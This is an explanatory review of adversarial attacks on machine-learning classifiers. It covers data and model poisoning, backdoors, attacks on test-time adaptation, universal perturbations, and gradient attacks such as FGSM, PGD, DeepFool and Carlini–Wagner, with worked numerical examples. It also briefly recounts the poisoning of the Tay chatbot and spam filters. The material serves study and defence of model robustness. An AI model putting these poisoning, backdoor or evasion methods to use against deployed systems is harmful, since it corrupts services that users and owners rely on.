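| Data poisoning | Before or during training | The training data | Wrong since training |
| Model poisoning | During training or before delivery | The parameters, or updates to them | Wrong since the attacker's change |
| Backdoor | During training or before delivery, then at test time | The training data or parameters, then the input | Wrong since the first part of the attack |
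| Bit-flip | Test time | The parameters in memory | Wrong until someone reloads the model |

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at test time and has not corrupted the model's parameters at any stage. The uncorrupted parameters distinguish evasion from bit-flip attacks, which also happen at test time, and from backdoor attacks, which also use an altered input.

### Systems that later learn from their inputs

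Some systems use the inputs they receive as new training data, so one altered input can be both an evasion attack and a poisoning attack. It is evasion insofar as the model with its current parameters θ₀ gives the input a wrong answer, and poisoning insofar as training on the input helps produce corrupted parameters θ₁.

Suppose the detector from the earlier example passes (0.4, 1.6), and its owner concludes that the input was harmless. A training step then subtracts half of the input from the weights to lower the score of similar inputs. The weights change from (3, −1) to (2.8, −1.8), and the original input (1, 1) scores 1 instead of 2. After a second such step, the weights are (2.6, −2.6) and (1, 1) scores 0, so the attacker can submit it without altering it.

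This kind of poisoning doesn't require the model to make a mistake first. Miller and colleagues describe early work on a spam filter that attackers could evade with innocent words and could also corrupt. They corrupted it by using a blacklisted address to send messages that resembled legitimate mail. The system labelled these messages as spam because of the address and used them to update the filter, which then associated ordinary words with spam.

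Vassilev and colleagues report several real cases and classify them all as poisoning. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations with users and had to be withdrawn in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious messages would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which caused the service to misclassify that family. In each case, the attacker acted after the model was first released but relied on the model still learning from new data.

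Owners often have good reasons to retrain a model. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors that protect industrial plants. A plant's normal signals drift over time, so operators retrain the detector on recent measurements. An attacker who can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, and a later attack will look normal.

### Models that adapt to each batch

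In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself to each batch of unlabelled inputs before answering them. The method is meant for inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as snowy photographs when the model was trained on clear ones. One person's input can therefore affect the model's answer to another person's input.

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) identified two ways to exploit this. The first is through batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that subtracts a mean μ from each internal value and divides the result by a standard deviation σ. Normally, μ and σ come from training and stay fixed, but many adaptation methods recalculate them from the test batch. The second is through the weights, because some methods also update some of these, for example to make the model more certain of its answers on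 the batch.

A batch of four inputs can illustrate the first weakness. Suppose a detector flags any input whose internal value is above the batch's mean. The values are 5, 1, 2 and 0, so the mean is 2 and the detector flags the first input. If the attacker controls the fourth input and raises its value from 0 to 16, the mean becomes 6. The first input is now below the mean, so the detector no longer flags it, even though the input itself hasn't changed.

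Wu and colleagues tested this with batches of 200 images from ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur and weather effects. In each trial, they picked one image at random as the victim and chose a wrong class for it. With 10 malicious images in the batch, the model assigned the untouched victim to the chosen class in at least 92.8 per cent of trials with each of six adaptation methods. In another attack, they tried only to cause as many errors as possible. Against the method that only recalculates μ and σ, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the other images from about 48 to 79 per cent.

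These tests strongly favored the attacker. Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could see the model's current parameters and everyone else's images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. In most experiments, they also put no limits on how the malicious images could look. The results mainly concern μ and σ, since the usual version of the attack did not account for the updates to the weights. Those updates made the attack slightly less successful.

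It is debatable whether this counts as evasion. If the whole batch is the input, a method that only recalculates μ and σ is a fixed function from 200 images to 200 answers. The attacker has altered 10 of the images, and the effect disappears with the next batch. This fits the definition of evasion, except that the errors occur on images nobody altered. If each image is a separate input, however, the attacker has changed the function that the model applies to the victim's image. Wu and colleagues take the second view insofar as they count μ and σ as parameters, and they distinguish their attack from both ordinary evasion and poisoning. If an adaptation method updates the weights and keeps them for the next batch, "poisoning" is the better word, because the damage can outlast the malicious inputs.

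In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "test-time data poisoning" for attacks on models that update their parameters at test time, and argue that earlier studies may have exaggerated the danger. In their version of the attack, the attacker knows the model's initial parameters but not its current ones, can't see other users' images and has to attack while the model is in service. The usual method of sending a model many slightly different inputs and comparing its answers no longer works well, because each query changes the model. Instead, the attacker trains a surrogate model to imitate the answers received so far.

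Even under these limits, simple adaptation methods failed badly. On CIFAR-10-C, which contains small corrupted images in ten classes, a model without adaptation misclassified about 44 per cent of images. TENT, a method that updates the model to make its answers more certain, reduced this error rate to about 20 per cent, but an attack raised it to 74 per cent. Two more advanced methods, CoTTA and ROID, which use slow-moving averages of the parameters, stayed below 21 per cent under every attack the group tried. On ImageNet-C, TENT's error rate under the strongest attack was 78 per cent, slightly better than the 82 per cent without adaptation. The group conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than people had believed. Their figures support this for CoTTA and ROID, but hardly for TENT on CIFAR-10-C, where the attacked model did much worse than one without adaptation.

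*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a later attack on test-time adaptation that resembles a backdoor. The target is a service that processes inputs from many users together. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a patch on an object that a victim will photograph, and submits altered images of other things to the service. When these images share a batch with the victim's, the attack aims to make the model assign any image with the trigger to the target class and classify the rest much as usual. Earlier attacks of this type pushed whole classes of images towards the target class, which then appeared suspiciously often among the model's answers.

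To prepare the images, the attacker works on a copy of the initial model. In each round, the attacker randomly splits a private collection of images into three groups: images with the trigger, which stand in for those to be attacked, images with small changes, and other images. The attacker then adjusts the small changes to move the model's predictions for the first group towards the target class while keeping its predictions for the third group the same. These two aims conflicted in 99.9 per cent of the steps, so Nguyen and Nguyen prioritised the attack's success. They report a success rate of around 90 per cent.

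Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that backdoor attacks were the only attacks in the literature that required control of both training and test data. Nguyen and Nguyen produce much the same behaviour as a backdoor in a cleanly trained model, using only test inputs. But they measure stealth by how normal the model's answers look to someone who does not know the correct classes, which is weaker than showing that other users' answers remain correct.

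Some defences keep more of the model fixed. Wu and colleagues mixed the values of μ and σ from training with those from the test batch, giving the training values a weight of 60 per cent. Combined with an adversarially trained model, this reduced the success rate of attacks using 20 malicious images on ImageNet-C to about 20 per cent. A larger number of malicious images could still overcome these defences. Adaptation methods that handle one input at a time avoid the problem entirely, although they usually perform worse. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, still leaves resistance to malicious inputs to future research and notes that current benchmarks mainly test natural changes in the data. It suggests that a model should be able to recognise inputs it should not learn from.

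### One change added to many inputs

A universal perturbation is a single change v that an attacker can add to many different inputs. In the untargeted version, f(x + v) ≠ y for most inputs x, and in the targeted version, f(x + v) = t for most of them. Vassilev and colleagues credit Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with showing how to construct small ones for image networks. The method goes through a sample of images one by one. If the current v doesn't make the network misclassify an image, the method adds the smallest further change that does, then shrinks v if it exceeds the allowed size. The resulting perturbation also works on most images outside the sample, and often on networks with a different design.

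Such a perturbation is easy to find for the linear detector. Adding v = (−0.6, 0.6) lowers the score of every input by 2.4. The first input, (1, 1), falls from 2 to −0.4, and the second, (1, 0.8), falls from 2.2 to −0.2. The rewritten weights (1, −1.5) also give the second input a score of −0.2. But with the original weights, it gets this score only if someone adds v to it, and otherwise it still scores 2.2. A universal perturbation is therefore evasion, however many inputs it affects.

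A targeted universal perturbation resembles a backdoor trigger, since both are patterns that send almost any image to one class. The attacker finds the perturbation in a clean model but plants a trigger through training. Some backdoor defences search a suspect model for a pattern that reliably causes misclassification. If the search finds one, the defender still has to work out whether somebody planted it.

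An attacker who can add the same v to every input, for example with a transparent sticker on a camera lens, can have the same effect as one who changes the model's parameters. A network's first layer typically starts by computing Wx + b, where x is the input, W is a table of weights and b is a list of biases. With the sticker, it computes W(x + v) + b, which equals Wx + (b + Wv). Changing the biases from b to b + Wv would have the same effect on every answer. The sticker is still an evasion attack because the stored biases remain b, and cleaning the lens restores the correct answers.

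## How an input is altered to reach each goal

Since the parameters θ stay fixed, an evasion attack searches the inputs close to x. An attacker who knows θ can calculate gradients, and most published white-box attacks use them to determine which pixels to change and in which direction. The attacks differ in how they define the best change and in how many steps they take to find it.

### The smallest change or the most confident error

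The attack that made the subject famous was targeted. Given an image x and a chosen label t, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change r with the smallest L2 norm for which f(x + r) = t, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. The condition f(x + r) = t is hard to optimise directly because the classifier's output jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient, so they minimised c|r| + L(θ, x + r, t), which adds the size of the change to the loss for label t.

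The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. A large c keeps the change small but may not alter the answer, while a small c lets the attack succeed with a larger change than it needs. Szegedy's group solved the problem repeatedly with different values of c. They wrote that they wanted the smallest c that works, which seems to be a slip, because c multiplies the size of the change in their formula and the smallest change should therefore come from the largest c that works. Their solver, L-BFGS, uses past gradients to estimate how a function curves. It would find the exact solution if the loss were convex, or bowl-shaped, but for a neural network it finds only an approximation.

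"Intriguing properties of neural networks" shows altered images that AlexNet, an early deep image network, classified as "ostrich" in every case. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. The direction of a change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still classified correctly.

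Biggio and colleagues instead fixed the budget and looked for the most confident error within it. Biggio and Roli prefer this version for security tests. They want the tester to plot accuracy against the budget, in a graph called a security evaluation curve, so that the owner can say how far performance drops if the changes stay below a given ε. They think the owner can learn only about an average level of change from the smallest sufficient changes.

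In a hypothetical example, the smallest change that fools one classifier is 0.3 for every image. For a second classifier, it is 0.1 for half the images and 0.5 for the other half. The average is 0.3 for both, but an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can't fool the first classifier on any image and can fool the second on half of them. However, an attack with budget ε can succeed whenever the smallest sufficient change is at most ε, so a tester who keeps the distance for each image can draw the same curve of success rate against budget. This part of Biggio and Roli's argument is therefore an objection to averaging the distances.

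Their point about confidence is harder to answer, because an input that only just crosses the boundary may fail if the owner retrains the model slightly or if the attacker worked on an imperfect copy. Biggio and Roli also report targeted attacks on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had learned to recognise 28 kinds of object. One version of the system rejected images whose internal representations were far from those of any training example. This helped only against small changes. When larger changes were allowed, the network's representation of an altered image became indistinguishable from that of the target class, although the image still looked nothing like that class. A test that used only changes just large enough to cause an error could have made this defence look better than it was.

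### An objective for each goal

Whichever way the attacker poses the problem, something has to measure progress towards a wrong answer. Let z_l(x′) be the logit of class l for the altered input. The two goals then lead to two objectives, both of which the attacker tries to make as large as possible:

- Untargeted: the max over l ≠ y of z_l(x′), minus z_y(x′).
- Targeted: z_t(x′), minus the max over l ≠ t of z_l(x′).

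The objective for forcing any wrong class is the margin of the correct class with its sign reversed, and the objective for forcing a chosen class is the margin of that class. The attack has succeeded once its objective is positive.

A small example will be useful for the rest of this section. Take the classifier that gives a dog the logits 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and −1 for "horse", and suppose its input consists of just two numbers. If the attacker adds δ₁ to the first number and δ₂ to the second, the logits become:

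- dog: 2 − 2δ₁
- cat: 1 + δ₁ − δ₂
- horse: −1 + δ₁ + 2δ₂

Before the input is changed, the untargeted objective is 1 − 2 = −1. The targeted objective is −1 − 2 = −3 for "horse" and −1 for "cat". As long as the classifier is still right, the untargeted objective equals the largest of the targeted objectives, which here is the one for "cat".

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe an untargeted attack as more efficient, but often less accurate, than attacking every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. It can be less accurate because the wrong class with the highest score at the start isn't always the one that needs the smallest change to reach.

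Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) still use the basic formulation in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. They look for the smallest change to an input that moves the model's answer into a set of allowed labels, and they make the problem solvable with the same kind of penalty that Szegedy's group used.

### What the loss gradient raises and lowers

Many attacks use the training loss, known as cross-entropy, in place of the margins above. Its gradient with respect to the logits is simple enough to derive in a few lines. For the correct class y,

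L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)).

The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is the probability pᵢ. The first term contributes −1 if i = y and 0 otherwise. So the full derivative is p_y − 1 for the correct class and pᵢ for every other class. The gradient is therefore the list of probabilities minus the one-hot label, a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 everywhere else.

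An untargeted attacker increases the loss for y by moving the input along this gradient. A targeted attacker replaces y with t in the loss and moves the input against the resulting gradient. The table shows the direction and strength of each attacker's push on the logits in the example.

| | Dog | Cat | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.705 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| Untargeted, climbing the loss of "dog" | −0.295 | +0.26 | +0.035 |
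| Targeted, descending the loss of "horse" | −0.705 | −0.26 | +0.965 |

The untargeted attacker pushes "dog" down and every other class up in proportion to its probability. "Cat" is pushed up about seven times as much as "horse" because it was already about seven times as probable. The targeted attacker pushes only "horse" up and every other class down, including "cat".

The attacker can change the logits only by changing the input. By the chain rule, the direction for the input is the sum of the gradients of the logits, each weighted by its number in the table. The gradients with respect to the two input numbers are (−2, 0) for "dog", (1, −1) for "cat" and (1, 2) for "horse". The untargeted direction is about (0.89, −0.19) and the targeted one is about (2.1, 2.2). Both attacks increase the first number but move the second in opposite directions.

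If the classifier is so confident that p_y is almost exactly 1, all the pushes in the untargeted row are close to zero, and the attacker has hardly any gradient to follow. The targeted pushes are then close to −1 for the correct class and +1 for the target, and all of them vanish only as the target's probability approaches 1, well after the target has become the most likely class. Using the margins avoids the problem at the logits, because a margin always pushes one class up by 1 and another down by 1.

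### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced an attack that needs only one gradient calculation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every entry of the input by the whole budget ε, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient for that entry. Their original formula was untargeted. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the targeted version, which differs in the label and in one sign:

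- Untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))
- Targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because of the L∞ limit. If the loss were linear in x with weights w, a change η would alter it by w·η. No entry of η may exceed ε in size, so the loss increases most when each entry is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. The size of the weight doesn't affect this choice, because changing one pixel by less than ε doesn't allow a larger change to another under this norm.

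In the example, the untargeted step (+ε, −ε) changes the logits to 2 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε and −1 − ε, so the classifier outputs "cat" once ε is above 0.25. The targeted step towards "horse", (+ε, +ε), gives logits of 2 − 2ε, 1 and −1 + 3ε, so the classifier outputs "horse" only when ε is above two-thirds.

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's score. Suppose a linear score has 784 weights, one per pixel, each either 0.05 or −0.05. If every pixel changes by 0.1 in the direction that pushes the score the same way, the score changes by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 3.92. If the signs of the pixel changes are random, most of their effects cancel and the score typically changes by only about 0.14. This helps explain why Szegedy's group needed a lot of random noise to do even a little damage.

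Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear functions. In one test, a network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. They took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence for their explanation.

Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and compute a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traces these regions exactly along a line from an input to its FGSM version. These two points usually lie in different regions, and the line between them crosses significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

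That conclusion seems too strong if it concerns the attack itself. FGSM only needs the gradient at x to still point in a useful direction after a step of ε, which doesn't require the network to be exactly linear between x and x′. Carlini and Wagner measured how the target's logit changes along the line from an original to an altered image and found the change close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. A curve can have many small bends and still be nearly straight overall. But they used their own attack, so their result doesn't show whether the same holds in the direction of the gradient's sign.

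### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones and recalculates the gradient after each. Under an L∞ limit it works as follows:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current x′, for the label y if the attack is untargeted and for t if it is targeted.
3. Move every entry by a small step α, in the direction that raises the loss of y or lowers the loss of t.
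4. Project the result back into the permitted region. Any entry more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and any pixel below 0 or above 1 goes back to the nearest valid value.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps.

Kurakin's group published a version of this as the iterative gradient sign method. Biggio and colleagues had used much the same procedure in 2013. Their attack scaled the gradient to a fixed length, whereas later versions use only the signs of its components. If a step went outside the permitted region, the attack projected the result back onto the region's edge, and it stopped when a step brought hardly any improvement. Biggio and Roli say that later researchers rediscovered such attacks independently.

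Taking small steps matters much more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. Carlini and Wagner tested FGSM and the iterative method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3, a network with 1,000 classes, had classified correctly. They let each attack use whatever ε it needed. FGSM always succeeded when any wrong class would do, but it succeeded for only 2 per cent of the images when the target was chosen at random and for none when the target was an unlikely class. The iterative method succeeded for 99 per cent of the images with a random target and 98 per cent with an unlikely one.

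FGSM's failures therefore came from the method, not the network. A single gradient is reliable only near x. An untargeted attacker who steps too far may still land in some wrong class, but a targeted attacker has to land in one particular region, which may lie to one side of the first gradient's direction or be small enough to overshoot.

### DeepFool: to the nearest boundary

DeepFool is an untargeted attack that looks for a small L2 change. It treats the network as linear around the current input, so the boundary between the correct class and each other class becomes a plane. The distance to each plane is the gap between the two classes' logits, divided by the L2 norm of the difference between their gradients. The attack moves the input to the nearest plane. Because the real network isn't linear, it then recalculates the planes and distances from the new point, and repeats until the predicted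 class changes.

In the example, the gap between "dog" and "cat" is 1, and their gradients differ by (3, −1), so the boundary with "cat" is 1/√10, or about 0.32, away. The boundary with "horse" is 3/√13, or about 0.83, away. DeepFool therefore picks "cat" and changes the input by (0.3, −0.1). Both logits are then 1.4, and any further change in the same direction gives a wrong answer. One step is enough because the example is linear.

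A targeted version of DeepFool cannot rely only on the plane between the correct class and the target, because a third class may have the highest logit there. In the example, the shortest change that reaches the plane between "dog" and "horse" is (0.69, 0.46). At that point the logits of "dog" and "horse" are both about 0.62, but the logit of "cat" has risen to 1.23, so the classifier outputs "cat". To reach "horse", the attacker has to make its logit higher than those of both other classes, which takes a change of at least 0.87.

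### The saliency-map attack: a few pixels at a time

Papernot and colleagues built a targeted attack for the L0 norm in the same paper that lists their four goals. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, the attacker uses gradients to calculate how much increasing both pixels in each possible pair would change the target's logit (a) and the sum of all the other logits (b). Among the pairs with a positive a and a negative b, the attacker changes the one with the largest −a × b, then repeats the process. The attack ends when the classifier gives the target class or when the attacker has changed more pixels than the limit allows.

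Suppose changing one pair of pixels raises the target's logit by 3 and lowers the total of the other logits by 1, while changing a second pair raises the target's logit by 2 and lowers the total of the others by 2. The products are 3 and 4, so the attacker picks the second pair. The rule excludes a pair that raises the target's logit by 10 but also raises the total of the others by 2. Carlini and Wagner criticise this rule because it treats all the other classes alike. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attacker does not change that pixel, even though the least likely class may have no chance of becoming the prediction.

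The search over pairs also takes a lot of computation. An image for Inception v3 has 299 × 299 × 3 entries, so the attack has to examine about 2³⁶ pairs at every step. Carlini and Wagner couldn't run the attack at that size and counted it as a failure on every ImageNet image.

Papernot's group started from a completely black image and altered it until the network classified it as a chosen digit. For some digits, people could recognise the target in the result, which might suggest that the network had learned roughly what those digits look like. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with stronger attacks and couldn't recognise any of the digits. A weak attack changes more of the image than it needs to, and the extra changes can make the network seem to have learned more about digits than it has.

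### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the search for the smallest change and tested systematically how best to pose it. For the L2 norm, their targeted attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max(G(x + δ), −κ),

where δ is the change and G(x′) is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target t. G is thus the target's margin with its sign reversed, and it falls below zero once the target leads.

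The confidence term κ sets how large the lead should be. In the example, G starts at 3 for the target "horse". With κ = 0, the second part of the formula reaches zero when "horse" draws level, and after that the attacker gains only by making the change smaller. With κ = 5, the attacker continues until "horse" leads by 5. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to measure the smallest distances. A larger κ produces the confident errors that Biggio and Roli want for security tests and makes an altered image more likely to fool a different model.

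The penalty constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to increasing the margin relative to keeping the change small. On MNIST digits, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that worked. When they compared objectives, they tried 20 values of c for each image and took 10,000 gradient steps with each value.

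Carlini and Wagner also needed to keep the pixels between 0 and 1. Cutting off values outside this range after each step can make optimisers that rely on earlier steps go wrong. They instead wrote each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always lies in the right range, and optimised w. They then rounded the result to the 256 brightness levels of an image file. Rounding can undo a very small change, and when this made the attack fail, they adjusted single pixels until it worked again.

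The L0 and L∞ norms needed different procedures. For L0, Carlini and Wagner ran the L2 attack, froze the pixel that contributed least, and repeated these steps until too few pixels were left for the attack to succeed. For L∞, the gradient of the norm affects only the most-changed pixel, so an optimiser tends to oscillate between two pixels. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes were below it.

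Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on 1,000 digits before choosing the margin of the logits. Three of the seven, all based on probabilities, often failed. With the tanh method, they succeeded on only 17 to 24 per cent of images when the target was the hardest wrong class. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, always succeeded, with changes about a quarter larger than the best objective needed. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless call it the worst of the seven, which contradicts their own results.

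Their explanation for the poor objectives also fits some better than others. When the target is unlikely, small changes to the input barely affect its probability. The gradient of that probability is therefore tiny at first and then grows very quickly, so no single value of c suits both stages. But the logarithm in cross-entropy removes most of this effect by keeping the gradient strong when the target is unlikely, as the table of pushes shows.

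For each image, they targeted every wrong class and recorded the easiest, the hardest, and one chosen at random. Their attacks reached the target every time, and the table gives the average change required.

| Norm | Images | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| L2 | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
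| L∞ | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| L∞ | ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| L0 (pixels) | MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| L0 (pixels) | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| L0 (pixels) | ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

The CIFAR-10 network was only 80 per cent accurate, so for about one image in five the easiest attack needed no change, which lowers the average. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 of the 1,000 classes, so the figures for the easiest and hardest targets are estimates. The three kinds of image also differ in size, so comparing one row with another is misleading.

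The new attacks were a clear advance in 2016. For the easiest target, they needed an average L2 change of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.32 on ImageNet, while DeepFool needed 2.11 and 0.91. But the paper slightly overstates the results. Its abstract says the new attacks are never worse than earlier ones, yet on CIFAR-10 the iterative gradient sign method needed a smaller L∞ change for the easiest target, 0.0078 compared with 0.0092. The paper also says an attacker can get any desired label on ImageNet by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is one brightness level, or about 0.004. This can't have been true of every image and target, because the average change was about one and a half levels for random targets and about two and a half for the hardest.

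Carlini and Wagner wanted a stronger attack mainly to test defensive distillation, a defence that seemed to stop nearly all earlier attacks. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first, dividing both networks' logits by a constant such as 100 during training. The logits are not divided when the second network is in use, so they are far too large. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation raised the average sum of their absolute values from 5.8 to 482. Softmax then gives probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer often rounds the gradient to exactly zero, which left earlier attacks without a gradient to follow.

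The new attack used the logits and reached its target on every image. Carlini and Wagner say the defence added almost no protection. That is fair for MNIST, where the L2 change needed to reach a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2, but on CIFAR-10 it nearly doubled, from 0.33 to 0.60. They also tried to make FGSM work by dividing the logits by the constant again, but it still failed and they couldn't explain why.

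All the distances in the table are upper limits, because a better search can only lower them. The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks for L2 and L∞, although none took more than a few minutes per image. Later work has reduced the amount of tuning. For example, AutoAttack, a set of attacks now widely used to test defences, chooses its own step sizes. Another method adds random noise to the gradient steps, so that the attacker draws many different adversarial examples instead of the one that earlier methods return. Zhang and colleagues write that this method was at first limited to targeted attacks, and they give an untargeted version.

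### Leaving the correct class but missing the target

A targeted attack can fail in two ways. The classifier may still give the correct answer, or it may give a wrong answer other than the one the attacker wanted. The second outcome would count as a success in an untargeted attack.

In the example, a targeted FGSM step towards "horse" with ε = 0.6 gives logits of 0.8 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0.8 for "horse". The classifier outputs "cat", although the attacker's gradient pushed "cat" down. Increasing the first number lowers "dog" and raises the other two classes, which cancels the second number's effect on "cat". The logit for "cat" therefore stays at 1 while the logit for "dog" falls below it. The same happens for every ε between 0.5 and two-thirds.

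More steps wouldn't help. The "horse" score minus the "cat" score is −2 + 3δ₂, so "horse" wins only if the second number rises by more than two-thirds, which is more than a budget of 0.6 allows. With a budget of 0.7, the same direction gives scores of 0.6, 1 and 1.1, and "horse" wins.

When the budget is large enough, a half-success is often only a step towards the target class. At ε = 0.6, the probability of "cat" is about 0.38 and that of "dog" only 0.31. An attacker who recalculates the gradient at this point pushes hardest against "cat", whereas the first gradient pushed hardest against "dog". With the margin objective, the switch is more abrupt, because the attacker ignores "dog" as soon as "cat" takes the lead and works only on the gap between "horse" and "cat". FGSM never recalculates its gradient, so it can't make this correction.

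Lowering the score of an input's current class doesn't necessarily make another class overtake it. *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) studied this attack on nonlinear SVMs that compute a separate score for each class. The attack made the input less typical of its current class without making it more typical of any other. The two highest scores could fall together without changing order, so the input wasn't assigned to any wrong class. This was most likely when each training example influenced only a small area around it, which left wide regions between the classes where the scores were almost flat.

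Han and Rubinstein instead minimise the current class's score divided by another class's score. The other class is the runner-up in an untargeted attack and the target in a targeted one. They report that, with several classes, this works better than lowering one score alone. However, the quotient works as intended only while both scores are positive. If the other class has a negative score, as unlikely classes often do in such SVMs, minimising the quotient raises both scores.

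Carlini and Wagner count a targeted attack as successful only if the classifier gives the chosen label, so an image that receives a different wrong label counts as a failure. When FGSM reached a random ImageNet target for only 2 per cent of the images, some of the other 98 per cent may well have received a different wrong label, but the published figures don't include the number. Those attempts would have worked for an attacker who only needs a photograph of a dog to be classified as something else.

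## How much harder a chosen class is than any wrong class

Forcing a chosen class is never easier than forcing any wrong class, because the target is itself a wrong class, so every targeted success is also an untargeted one. It may be slightly or much harder, depending on where the classifier's decision regions lie.

### What follows from the definitions

Take an input x that the classifier gets right. Let d_t be the size of the smallest change that moves x into the region of a wrong class t, and let d be the size of the smallest change that produces any wrong answer. Two relations follow:

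- The untargeted distance d is the smallest of the targeted distances. The change of size d puts x in some wrong class s, so d_s is at most d. No d_t can be below d, because a change that reaches t already produces a wrong answer.
- With two classes, there is only one wrong class t, so the goals coincide and d = d_t.

The definitions don't determine how much harder it is to force a chosen class than any wrong class. Suppose an untargeted attacker with a certain budget can fool a ten-class classifier on 90 per cent of images. On each of these images, the attacker can force at least one of the nine wrong classes, so the targeted success rate with the same budget, averaged over all nine targets, is at least 10 per cent. It could be as high as 90 per cent if the attacker can force every wrong class on those same images.

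These relations hold for the smallest changes that exist, but an attack returns only the smallest change it has found. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) points out that an attack aimed at one class may find a valid untargeted example along the way. If that example requires a smaller change than the one the untargeted attack found, the tester should use the size of that smaller change as the untargeted distance.

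### When another class is in the way

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and scores class 1 as x₁, class 2 as x₂ and class 3 as −x₁. The input (2, 1) gets the scores 2, 1 and −2, so the classifier outputs class 1.

Classes 1 and 2 tie where x₁ = x₂. The nearest such point to the input (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5), at a distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Classes 1 and 3 tie where x₁ = 0, and the nearest such point is (0, 1), at a distance of 2. But the scores there are 0, 1 and 0, so the classifier outputs class 2. For class 3 to win, −x₁ has to exceed both x₁ and x₂. The region where this happens is closest to the input at (0, 0), where all three classes tie, at a distance of √5, or about 2.24.

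With a budget of 1, an attacker can therefore cause an error and can force class 2, but can't force class 3.

The example also illustrates a method for proving that an attack can't reach a class within a given distance. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, divide the gap between two classes' scores by the fastest rate at which any change to the input can close it. The gap between classes 1 and 3 is 4 and closes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so class 3 can't win within a distance of 2. For class 2, the same calculation gives 0.71. The smallest of these targeted limits is also a limit for untargeted attacks. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) computes its untargeted score this way.

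The limit for class 2 is exact here. The limit for class 3 is below the true value of 2.24, because its calculation uses only two classes and leaves out the one between them. For a real network, the fastest rate is also hard to calculate. Weng and colleagues estimate it from a sample of gradients, so the result is not guaranteed.

### Measurements at four image sizes

The most systematic comparison of the two goals is the 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. To find out how the gap changes with the number of input values, n, they shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. With three colour values per pixel, n rises from 12,288 to 480,000. They didn't compare small digits with large photographs because those differ in content as well as size.

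They did this for three collections. VegSeed has 15 kinds of vegetable seed, Food-30 has 30 dishes, and ResynthDB has pictures from 10 image generators, where the classifier has to tell which generator made each picture. For each collection and size they trained sixteen models, one for each combination of four network designs and four training methods. The methods were ordinary training, adversarial training (on attacked images), and two that clean up the image before classifying it, one by JPEG compression and the other by removing noise.

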